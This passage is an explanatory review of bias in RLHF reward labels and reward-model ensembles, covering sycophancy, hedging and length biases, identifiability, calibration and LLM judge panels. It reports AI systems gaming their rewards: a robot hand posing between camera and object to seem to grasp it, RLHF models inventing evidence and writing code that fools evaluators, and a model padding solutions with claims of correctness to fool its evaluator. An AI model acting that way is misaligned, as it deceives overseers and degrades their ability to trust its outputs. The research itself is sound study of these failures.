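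The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. If the reward tracked accuracy, this figure would be near zero. The largest of the three models (about 7 billion parameters) did no better than the smallest (0.4 billion).

They next asked another language model for N answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the measured gap predicted, a larger N made the chosen answer sycophantic more often where the reward model favored agreement and less often where it favored correction.

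The 30 to 40% figure is probably less reliable than the direction of the effect. Instructions to support the user also change an answer's tone, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have scored answers higher for their encouraging style as well as their agreement. Also, not every prompt contained a factual error; one asked for the model's favorite color and suggested blue.

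The experiments also measured the reward models' scores rather than the raters' choices, so they did not establish B itself. Earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, which Shapira and colleagues cite, supports that first step. It found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

Raters might favor agreement with the user because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it. It would apply to Chatbot Arena, a popular source of preference data in which users vote on answers to their own prompts.

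The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example in the table, a penalty of 0.85 would keep the trained model exactly as sycophantic as the base model. Applying the penalty requires detecting agreement and knowing which beliefs are false, and the preference labels provide neither.

The theory assumes unlimited comparisons, which would leave no epistemic uncertainty about what raters choose. The three real reward models were trained on finite data, and Shapira and colleagues did not record how uncertain the models were.

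### Biases that persist in newer reward models

The reward models in those experiments were small and fairly old. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, of which only DeBERTa is old, and one of the others leads RewardBench 2, a public ranking of reward models. Hedged correct answers lost 22.6 points on average, but the loss varied widely between the five models, and other features also affected the scores.

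| Reward model | Accuracy change when the correct answer is hedged | Accuracy change when the correct answer is wordy | Agreement with a user's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | −9 points | +34 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −31 points | −12 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −23 points | −14 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −23 points | −25 points | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −27 points | −8 points | 31% |

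DeBERTa lost the least from hedging, partly because it was near chance to begin with. On grade-school mathematics, the leading model, Skywork-Llama-8B, scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

The last column counts only questions that the reward model got right when the user suggested no answer, so the agreement it records can't be explained by the user being better informed. Even the best of the five reward models favored the user's wrong answer on about a quarter of these questions.

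The wordiness test compared a wrong answer with a concise correct answer and with a rewrite of that correct answer two to three times as long. DeBERTa showed the familiar preference for length, picking the correct answer 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was wordy.

The four newer models have the opposite problem. Their developers curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues find that such efforts can overcorrect. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 56.2% when the correct answer became longer, so removing a known bias from labels evidently does not necessarily make them track correctness.

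Two other features had smaller or less regular effects. When a question listed its possible answers in a sentence, the newer models tended to do better if the correct answer came first. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the difference was 24 points on mathematics and less than 2 on a broad test of knowledge. All five models also gave slightly higher or lower scores to text that resembled the output of particular language models. The correlations between score and resemblance averaged about 0.1, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4.

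Fein and colleagues removed some of these biases after training. They gave a reward model pairs of answers that differed only in hedging, found the direction in its internal representation that separated them, and deleted it. The penalty for hedging fell to less than 2 points in the four newer models, and for DeBERTa it became a small bonus. The same approach failed for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones.

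The goal in these tests was a correct answer, which the benchmarks' answer keys supplied. Fein and colleagues tested the five finished reward models but did not examine the labels used to train them, so some of the biases may have arisen in training and not in the labels. Raters in other datasets disliked hedging, which makes the labels a plausible source of the hedging bias, but this is not evidence about the source of the bias involving position in a list. The tests also did not include an ensemble or a posterior, so the reward models' uncertainty about the answers they misranked is unknown.

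### Labelers misled by the system they are training

The label bias described so far is fixed, but bias can also grow during training, when the system learns to produce outputs that labelers misjudge.

An early example comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which made preference learning practical for large neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a video game and chose the clip that better matched a short description of the task, typically in three to five seconds. A reward model trained on these choices then guided the robot's training.

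When OpenAI announced this work, it described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The labels were based on how the scene looked from one camera, while the researchers wanted an actual grasp. OpenAI presented the case as an anecdote and didn't count how many labels were wrong. It addressed the problem by adding thick lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

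In the published method, Christiano and colleagues estimated uncertainty by training several reward models on different samples of the comparisons, then asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it made performance worse. OpenAI did not report how much the models disagreed about the grasping clips. In any case, asking people about more such clips would have produced more wrong labels as long as they mistook the hovering hand for a grasp.

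Christiano and colleagues also allowed for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. This assumption covers careless mistakes but not an optical illusion that fools everyone. On some tasks where the researchers knew the true reward, however, training on human choices worked better than training on that reward, perhaps because people gave useful credit for partial progress.

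The method later became the basis of RLHF for language models, where an answer can look right but be wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared human approval with correctness before and after training, on two tasks where they could check the answers. In one, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Three to five people without time limits had already determined the correct answer. In the other, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests for that problem (34 on average).

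For the first task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. Because they lacked enough human judgments to train a reward model for programming, they imitated the way people check code. In a pilot study, evaluators ran only two or three simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

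After training, 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students judged the outputs. The readers had three minutes for each question and the students had ten minutes for each program. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
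|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first row, the evaluators were wrong after training on 58.5% of questions with two possible answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The time limit probably contributed to their errors, but it cannot explain the change because it was the same before and after training.

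Evaluators said the trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence and built consistent arguments for false conclusions. The models' programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes people look for. Some passed every test the evaluators wrote but failed the full set of tests.

Wen and colleagues also report that evaluators' verdicts on programs had a correlation of 0.49 with correctness and 0.63 with each other. If evaluators' mistakes were independent, given whether the program was correct, the second figure would be 0.49 × 0.49, or about 0.24. The evaluators must therefore have tended to make the same mistakes on the same programs.

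The evaluators recorded their own confidence, and after RLHF they more often accepted wrong outputs with high confidence. Wen and colleagues warn against reading these confidence ratings as probabilities, because the payment scheme discouraged evaluators from answering 50%. The researchers did not record the uncertainty of the two learned reward models. The programming reward was a fixed rule, so it had no uncertainty.

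The models were small by today's standards, with 7 billion parameters each, so the exact rates may not carry over to larger ones. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the flawed programs with a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. The probe had been almost perfect at recognizing flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did no better than chance on programs from ordinary RLHF.

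The results also show a limit to what new labels can correct. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons throughout training kept the system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. This works when the reward model has mispredicted people's judgments, because new labels correct those predictions. In the experiments of Wen and colleagues, people seeing the trained model's outputs for the first time approved of them more often than people had approved of its outputs before training. If their verdicts had been used as new training labels, those labels would have marked as correct many of the wrong answers the model had learned to give.

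## Can tests on the labels expose a bias that the labels share?

Most developers have only the labels and no medical records or answer key to compare them to. They set some labels aside during training and use them afterwards to check the reward model's accuracy, its calibration and the width of its intervals. These checks can reveal many faults in the model, but not a bias that the held-out labels share with the training labels.

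### One set of labels, many explanations

Suppose that the probability of every label depends only on the sum v(x) + b(x), where v(x) is an answer's true value and b(x) is the label bias for that answer. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this sum takes the place of the score r(x). Now choose any function h(x) and define

v′(x) = v(x) + h(x)

b′(x) = b(x) − h(x)

Adding v′ and b′ cancels h, so their sum equals v + b for every answer. Every possible dataset therefore has the same probability under v′ and b′ as under v and b, and no number of labels can change the odds between the two explanations.

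The ten-point example has at least these three explanations:

| Explanation | True value of hedged, correct answer | True value of flat, wrong answer | Bias (hedged, flat) | Average ratings (hedged, flat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters punish hedging | 8 | 5 | −2, +2 | 6, 7 |
| Raters are unbiased | 6 | 7 | 0, 0 | 6, 7 |
| Raters reward hedging | 4 | 9 | +2, −2 | 6, 7 |

The three explanations fit the ratings equally well, although they disagree about which answer is better and by how much. So v is not *identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it uniquely.

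An assumption about b can rule out some explanations. If b is the same for all answers to a prompt, h must be constant too, and the difference in value between two answers becomes identifiable. If b is zero, only the explanation with unbiased raters remains. But we can't confirm either assumption from these labels, because the labels would look the same if the assumption were false.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a version of this for panels of automated judges, meaning several reward models or language models that score the same answers. In their setup, each judge's score is the answer's quality, plus an offset for the prompt, plus an error that depends on the answer. If a function h of the answer averages to zero over the possible answers to the prompt, then adding h to the quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the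 scores unchanged, and so the judges' disagreement too. They conclude that identifying an error that all the judges share takes outside evidence or further assumptions, because the scores alone cannot do it.

### Accuracy, calibration and coverage

Suppose that raters split 70–30 in favor of the flat wrong answer on every pair in a held-out set. A reward model that has learned this preference agrees with 70% of the held-out choices, the best possible result, while a model that ranks the correct answer first agrees with only 30%. If each model gives its preferred answer a 70% chance of winning, the average log-loss is 0.611 for the biased model and 0.950 for the other. A developer who picks the model with the better held-out results will therefore pick the biased one.

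Some audits look for labeling mistakes by flagging labels that differ from a trained model's predictions. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests such an audit on labels that outline objects in images. It warns that the audit underestimates severe bias, because a model that has learned the corrupted outlines will predict them too.

Calibration curves have the same limitation, and acting on them can do harm. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, study labels that record whether something is true of each case. If an annotator wrongly answers "yes" in a share a of the negative cases and rightly answers "yes" in a share c of the positive ones, then

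share of "yes" labels = a + (c − a) × share of true positives

For example, let a be 20% and c be 95%, and take the cases to which a predictor gives a 40% probability. If 40% of them really are positive, the predictor is perfectly calibrated on these cases. But the annotator answers "yes" in 50% of them, so the forecast looks 10 points too low. Recalibrating the predictor to the labels would raise its forecast to 50%, which is 10 points too high. A larger test set would only measure the 50% more precisely. Hanada and Futami show that averaging several annotators or taking a majority vote does not in general remove the problem.

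They tested this on four datasets with known labels, which they corrupted by simulating two to four annotators with different error rates. The table gives the calibration error against the original labels, in percentage points, for a method that adjusts the predictions in each bin separately.

| Dataset | Before recalibration | Recalibrated to the annotators | Recalibrated with a correction for their errors |
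|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 6.58 | 9.17 | 0.80 |
| CreditDefault | 8.43 | 9.06 | 1.51 |
| HMDA | 6.44 | 11.39 | 0.79 |
| MEPS | 10.65 | 10.56 | 2.39 |

Recalibrating to the annotators made three of the four predictors worse and barely changed the other. Doing so with two other recalibration methods made all four worse. Hanada and Futami also tried labels from real people, who had sorted images into animals and vehicles. Recalibrating to those labels improved calibration against them but worsened it against the dataset's reference labels.

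Conformal prediction is a popular way to put intervals around a model's predictions, partly because its guarantee holds for any model. It measures how far the predictions fall from a set of held-out labels, then makes the intervals just wide enough to contain, say, 90% of those labels. New labels from the same source will fall inside the intervals at least 90% of the time.

This guarantee covers labels, which may differ from the true values. Suppose that an answer has true value v, that raters share a bias b, and that their ratings are normally distributed around v + b with a standard deviation of 1. If the model predicts v + b exactly, a 90% interval extends 1.64 points to either side. The interval always contains v if raters overrate the answer by 1 point and never does if they overrate it by 2 points, but it covers 90% of held-out labels in both cases.

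Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) are more optimistic, and argue in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* that users can usually ignore errors in the labels. In one experiment on images, where the intervals are sets of possible categories, they set the intervals with labels from single annotators. These labels differed from the majority answer of about 50 annotators on 5% of images. Coverage of the majority answer rose from 90% to about 93%, because noise spreads the labels out, which makes the sets larger.

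The result depends on the errors going in all directions. In simulations, the intervals did not contain the true value often enough when every error pushed the label upward, when errors pulled labels toward the average, or when annotators mistook the rarest category for the most common one. Einbinder and colleagues describe failures as mostly adversarial or pathological, but they also note that the last of these errors is not uncommon in medicine, where an annotator may mark a rare abnormality as normal. Raters who mark down every hedge also err in one direction. The image experiment treated the majority vote of 50 annotators as the truth, so a mistake most of them shared would have counted as correct. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) drops all assumptions about the errors and finds that they can push coverage either up or down.

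### Errors that new labels can reveal

Held-out labels are still worth having, because a reward model can also be wrong about the labels. Its total error splits into two parts:

r(x) − v(x) = [r(x) − (v(x) + b(x))] + b(x)

The bracketed term is the model's misfit, the gap between its score and the score that would reproduce the labels. The rest is label bias. New labels from the same raters can expose misfit, which is useful because the model's uncertainty estimate often fails to reflect it.

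Jiménez and colleagues trace this omission to how researchers estimate epistemic uncertainty. A model's expected error comes from noise in the labels, systematic misfit, and variation between the models that training might have produced. The usual estimates measure only the variation, because measuring misfit requires knowing the distribution that generated the labels.

Their main example uses an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task, whose disagreement is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The networks learn a curve from points with a single input x between 0 and 1. Below 0.4, the curve swings up and down about seven times and the data have almost no noise. Above 0.4, the curve is smooth but the data are noisy. Training includes regularization, which favors simple functions, so the networks flatten some of the swings. Because they all make this mistake in much the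 same way, they disagree little and the epistemic estimate stays low. The networks also estimate the noise, and that estimate rises to account for the points they miss. A user would wrongly conclude that the data below 0.4 are noisy and that the model has little left to learn there.

The ensemble also understated the variation. Its ten networks trained on the same data and differed only in details such as their random starting points. When Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 fresh datasets and trained ten networks on each, the predictions varied more than the ensemble's had. They recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and checking for misfit separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge.

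In the example, a few new points below 0.4 would be enough to expose the error, because they would lie close to the true curve and too far from the prediction for noise to explain. Collecting several labels for the same item can also separate noise from ignorance. Suppose a model gives a 50% probability that raters prefer the first answer in each of 100 pairs. Raters may be evenly split on every pair, or they may be unanimous on every pair but choose the first answer in half of them. These cases look the same with one label per pair, but with two, raters agree half the time in the first case and always in the second. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) uses repeated labels to guarantee that a model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty matches the actual randomness on average. Raters may still all agree on the wrong answer.

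Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, asks whether an ensemble's disagreement can itself pass a test. For some pairs, the five networks in a reward model might all give the flat answer a 70% chance of winning. For other pairs, they might give 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, which also average 70%. Ordinary calibration requires raters to choose the flat answer in 70% of all these pairs combined, while Hoarau's *epistemic calibration* requires 70% in each group separately.

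If a model meets this condition, the networks' disagreement says nothing more about the label once their average is known. Hoarau presents this as an impossibility theorem: the spread of an epistemically calibrated model cannot encode bias. The reason is visible in an identity. If f is the share of raters who choose the flat answer in a group and p is one network's prediction, then

average of (p − f)² = variance of p + (average of p − f)²

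A model is epistemically calibrated exactly when the left side, the average squared error, equals the variance, so the last term, the squared bias, must be zero. In the group with varied predictions, the variance is 0.02. If raters chose the flat answer 85% of the time in that group, the average squared error would be about 0.043, so the model would fail the test.

Hoarau concludes from this that a model that passes the test deserves trust for individual predictions, whereas Jiménez and colleagues argue that no estimate can capture epistemic uncertainty completely. He considers the two positions complementary because his condition averages over all cases that receive the same set of predictions. A model could therefore pass even if raters chose the flat answer 60% of the time in half of those cases and 80% in the other half.

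The test can distinguish between methods that perform similarly on ordinary measures. On a simple artificial dataset, Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly epistemically calibrated, because the best boundary between the two classes was a straight line. On photographs, it did worse than every other method designed to satisfy the condition except random forests. However, f is a frequency of recorded labels, so if 70% of raters choose the flat wrong answer and all five networks predict 70%, the model passes with no error.

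### Sources that err differently

Comparing labels from sources with different faults can reveal something about the labels' errors. Suppose that three raters each judge whether an answer is correct, that each is right 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. Any two will agree on 68% of answers (0.8² + 0.2²). An analyst who sees only the agreement rate can work backward from 68% to 80%. If the raters differ in accuracy, the three pairs give three agreement rates, which is enough to find all three accuracies.

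This is a simple case of Dawid and Skene's 1979 model. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) reviews the proofs that three annotators are enough to identify the model under mild conditions. Hanada and Futami use a version of it to estimate the error rates for their correction. They note that one ambiguity remains. Raters who are wrong 80% of the time would agree as often as raters who are wrong 20% of the time, so the analyst must assume that at least one rater does better than chance.

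The method works because it assumes that raters make independent mistakes, which rules out any bias h that they all share. When raters do share mistakes, their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are. For example, the verdicts of the evaluators who checked programs for Wen and colleagues had a correlation of 0.63 with each other. An analyst who assumed independent mistakes and equally good evaluators would infer a correlation with correctness of 0.79 (the square root of 0.63), but the actual correlation was 0.49. *JABER* (2026), which studies labeling by people and AI systems together, also warns that a system that treats their agreement as independent evidence may become overconfident and accept a wrong label.

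A study of short videos shows how far differences between sources can help. In *Uncertainty as Remedy*, Shao, He and colleagues (2026) wanted to rank videos by how much they would satisfy users. Kuaishou, the video company, mostly observes behavior, so the model learns from eight predicted behaviors, including clicks, watch time, likes and shares. These often conflict. For example, a misleading title may attract many clicks to a video that few people finish.

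The model gives each video a score μ and an uncertainty σ², and the probability that video i should rank above video j is

Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

If some behaviors favor i and others favor j, no pair of scores can agree with them all, and a larger σ² reduces the penalty for a wrong prediction. Shao and colleagues also trained σ² to follow this conflict directly. They measured how much a video's rank varied across the eight behaviors and added a penalty whenever a video with clearly more conflict received a lower σ² than one with less.

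They then compared the average ranking from the behaviors with a ranking based on questionnaires about user satisfaction. Over 3 million samples, the gap between the two rankings correlated at 0.65 with the model's uncertainty. Uncertainty did track label bias here, if questionnaires are a good guide to satisfaction.

This is compatible with the identifiability argument because the eight behaviors err in different ways, and the data reveal those differences but not an error that all eight share. If every behavior overrated videos that make people angry, the ranks would agree, and σ² would be low for the videos with the largest bias.

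For a pair of videos i and j, the gap is the difference between the share of behaviors that favor i and the users' real preference, which is 1 if they prefer i and 0 if they prefer j. When the behaviors split four to four, the gap is 0.5 whichever video is better. When all eight agree, there is no conflict, and the gap is 0 if they are right and 1, its maximum, if they are wrong. Uncertainty that increases with conflict among the behaviors therefore rises with the average gap only if unanimous behaviors are usually right. The correlation suggests that they usually were on this platform, but the behaviors alone could not have shown this.

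Shao and colleagues describe the uncertainty they model as mainly aleatoric, so collecting more of the same behavioral data would not reduce it. They measured the correlation on a ranking system that was also trained on questionnaire answers, so the result does not show how well uncertainty learned from behavior alone would track the bias.

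## What do ensembles and uncertainty penalties protect against?

The eight behaviors that Kuaishou recorded had different errors, so comparing them could reveal some of those errors. Most developers have only one kind of label, so they train several reward models on the same labels, average the scores, and treat disagreement as a warning. This protects against errors that vary from one model to the next. But if all the models have learned to penalize hedging, the average score penalizes it just as much, and there is no disagreement to warn the developers.

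### Shared and separate errors

Suppose that J reward models score an answer whose true value is v, and write model j's score as

rⱼ = v + c + uⱼ

The *shared error* c is the same for every model, while the separate error uⱼ is specific to model j. Both vary from answer to answer. We assume that all these errors average zero over the possible answers and are independent of one another, and that the separate errors have the same variance, Var(u). If every model has learned from the labels to score hedged answers too low, that bias is part of c, which is then negative for hedged answers and positive for unhedged ones.

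The average score is v + c + ū, where ū is the average of the separate errors. Averaging J independent errors divides their variance by J, so the error of the average score has variance

Var(c) + Var(u)/J

To measure disagreement, take the squared distance of each score from the average score, and average these over the J models. Subtracting the average score from rⱼ removes both v and c and leaves uⱼ − ū. The expected disagreement is therefore

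((J − 1)/J) × Var(u)

Afrin and Shihab derive both formulas. Adding models reduces the effect of the separate errors but does not change Var(c), which does not affect how much the models disagree. In the two panels of five models below, every model has an error variance of 1.

| Panel | Var(c) | Var(u) | Error variance of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
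| Mostly separate errors | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

The panel whose members disagree nine times as much is more accurate, with less than a third of the other panel's error variance. A developer who took agreement as a sign of quality would choose the less accurate panel.

Disagreement may still help identify bad answers within one panel, but only if Var(u) differs between answers. If the errors are normally distributed with the same variances for every answer, disagreement about an answer is statistically independent of the average's error on it. In practice, Var(u) tends to be larger for answers unlike the training data, because the labels constrain the models less there. High disagreement then correctly indicates that the average is less reliable.

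Shared error matters more when a system searches for high scores. In *best-of-K* selection, a language model writes K answers and a developer keeps the one with the highest score, which tends to be an answer with a positive error. Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on the expected overstatement, apart from any offset common to all answers to the prompt. If the errors are normally distributed, it is at most

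√(2 × error variance of the average × log K)

With K = 32, this is 2.5 for the panel with mostly shared errors and 1.4 for the other panel. Adding ever more models would lower the 1.4 toward 0.8 but barely change the 2.5.

There is also a proof that ensembles work if c is zero. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) show that when a language model is trained on the average of n reward models, its expected true reward approaches what training on the true reward itself would give, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that the reward models' errors average to zero on every answer. They leave systematic biases to future work.

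### How much variety do random seeds provide?

Reward models trained on the same labels can differ in their pretraining (when a network first learns from general text) or only in their fine-tuning on the labels. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues compared the two cases in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five copies of the language model T5, changing only the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models for each of three tasks: judging summaries of Reddit posts, judging an assistant's replies, and checking whether summaries were consistent with their sources.

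The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out labels, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. They differed much more when used to select answers. On the Reddit and assistant tasks, two models with different pretraining chose different answers from the same 16 more than half the time. The labels did not determine how to score many of the answers that matter in selection, so the models scored them differently.

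Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models and used them to choose among Reddit summaries. They used a larger reward model to measure how often the chosen summary was better than one the language model produced without selection.

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90% |

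The ensemble with different pretraining removed about a third of the losses, while the one with shared pretraining removed about a seventh. Models that start from the same network evidently share some errors that fine-tuning with a new seed doesn't remove.

The larger reward model had been trained on the same labels, so it could share their biases. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those labels. Ensembles again did better than single models, but the new comparison also showed more cases in which further training had made the outputs worse.

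Some failures survived even in ensembles with different pretraining:

- The assistant learned to answer in lists. About 8% of the replies in the training data had this format, compared with roughly half after RLHF.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much more from the original post.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers.

The labels only partly explain this. Raters chose slightly longer summaries and slightly favored copying, and training exaggerated both tendencies. But lists were about equally common in the replies raters preferred and those they rejected, so a simple preference in the labels doesn't explain why the reward models scored lists highly. The models seem to have extrapolated in the same direction once the assistant's replies moved away from the training data.

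Shared error therefore includes more than label bias. Models can also make the same mistakes because they have similar designs and training. New ratings of list-heavy replies could correct such a mistake, but if raters prefer long summaries, their new ratings would match the reward models' error.

### Judges from different companies

Many developers now use general-purpose language models as judges, and a panel drawn from several companies might seem to offer variety that changing the random seed does not. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on four datasets. Two asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and a third asked which of two explanations is more likely. For these three, the reference was the majority answer from the 100 people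 who answered each question. The fourth, RewardBench, asks which of two responses is better and has its own fixed answers.

Kohli summarized the panel by the number of independent judges that would be worth as much:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. In the decomposition above, ρ is the shared fraction of the variance, Var(c)/(Var(c) + Var(u)), so the two panels of five are equivalent to 1.1 and 3.6 independent models. In Kohli's main dataset ρ was 0.39, which makes nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with that correlation could never raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

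| Task | Worth in independent judges | Majority vote of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between sentences, main dataset | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Relation between sentences, second dataset | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier of two explanations | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better of two answers (RewardBench) | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because finding the best judge requires the reference answers. The correlations between judges' errors are stronger evidence against the panel. Two judges from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, barely more than the 0.39 for judges from different companies. The three most similar pairs all came from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation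 to 0.46.

Some questions are harder for everyone, which would produce correlated errors even without a common bias. To allow for this, Kohli grouped the questions by how much people had disagreed about them and simulated judges who erred independently within each group. On the main dataset, the simulated panel reached 94% accuracy, 22 points above the real one. Shared difficulty accounted for only 7% of this gap, or 13.5% with a finer grouping. The true share may be larger, because human disagreement only roughly measures how hard a question is for language models, but correlated errors make the panel less useful whatever their cause.

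Disagreement between the judges was still a useful sign of error. On the main dataset, the majority was wrong on 37% of the 681 questions where the judges disagreed and on 9% of the 319 where they were unanimous. Keeping only the unanimous verdicts would therefore have cut the error rate from 28% to 9%. But the judges were unanimously wrong on 29 of the 1,000 questions (2.9%), compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges, and no stricter filter on disagreement could remove those mistakes. Afrin and Shihab warn that such filters can discard hard cases while keeping confidently wrong ones.

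The human reference has limits too. Kohli estimates that panels of people are equivalent to about twice as many independent judges as panels of the language models, but the human majority's answer is treated as correct, so that majority can never be counted as wrong.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes did not help much. The Dawid-Skene method, which assumes that judges err independently, scored 70.7% on the main dataset, below a simple majority vote. Across all four datasets, neither Dawid-Skene nor a vote weighted by each judge's known accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap to independent judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) also warns that a method that ignores dependence between judges can be confidently wrong.

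### Optimizing against a panel

Kohli's judges answered a fixed set of questions. In RLHF and best-of-K selection, the panel's scores also determine which answers a system produces, so scoring errors matter most on the answers the panel scores highest.

Afrin and Shihab tested best-of-K selection on problems with known solutions. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, and five reward models scored the answers. The researchers set aside 120 problems for the final test. On 44 of those, at least one of the 32 answers was correct.

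| How the answer was chosen | Correct choices, out of a possible 44 |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| Average of the five scores | 12 |
| Average minus an uncertainty penalty | 13 |
| Lowest of the five scores | 13 |

Averaging five reward models worked better than using one. Compared with all five single models, not just the best, the average raised the share of problems with a correct choice by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also overrated its chosen answers less. The penalty beat the plain average by one problem, far too few to distinguish from chance. The average still ranked a wrong answer above a correct one on 32 of the 44 problems. The language model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the ranking of methods might differ for a stronger model.

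Training puts more pressure on a panel than choosing among 32 answers does. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a language model on GSM8K without using the correct answers. An evaluator read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". At first, the model acted as its own evaluator, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching that of a model trained with the correct answers.

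When Rentschler and Roberts continued the training for much longer, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The solutions had become formulaic and either repeated the final answer many times or contained the claim that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

They then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators: the model itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but late in training it again kept rising while accuracy fell. The model had found empty arguments that most of the evaluators accepted. The experiment did not include a penalty on disagreement, but one would have had little effect by then because the evaluators disagreed so little. In the version with one evaluator, showing that evaluator the correct answer to just 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse.

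### Subtracting the uncertainty

Pessimism about answers on which the models disagree often takes the form

penalized score = mean − λ × standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are taken over the models' scores for the answer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ = 1 and a system must choose one of three answers.

| Answer | Mean score | Standard deviation | Penalized score | True value |
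|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | −1 |
| Familiar, overrated | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Familiar, good | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Without the penalty, the system would choose the novel answer, which has a true value of −1. With any λ above about 0.43, it instead chooses the familiar overrated answer, which is worth 0.5. That is an improvement, but the good answer is worth 1.6, and no λ makes the system choose it. The two familiar answers have the same standard deviation, so the overrated one's penalized score is always 0.4 higher. The overrated answer's error is 1.5, or fifteen times its standard deviation.

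Other forms of pessimism have the same blind spot. Hahami and colleagues show that several popular rules are special cases or approximations of one formula, in which τ sets the degree of caution:

−τ × log(average of e^(−r/τ) over the models)

An ensemble's scores can be combined by averaging e^(−score/τ) across the models, taking the logarithm, and multiplying by −τ. When τ is very large, the result is the mean score. As τ approaches zero, it becomes the lowest score in the ensemble. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ, so it penalizes variance rather than standard deviation. Adding the same error c to every model's score multiplies each term in the average by e^(−c/τ), and taking the logarithm and multiplying by −τ turns that factor back into c. The result therefore rises by exactly c for any τ, so changing the degree of caution does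 not change the effect of a shared error.

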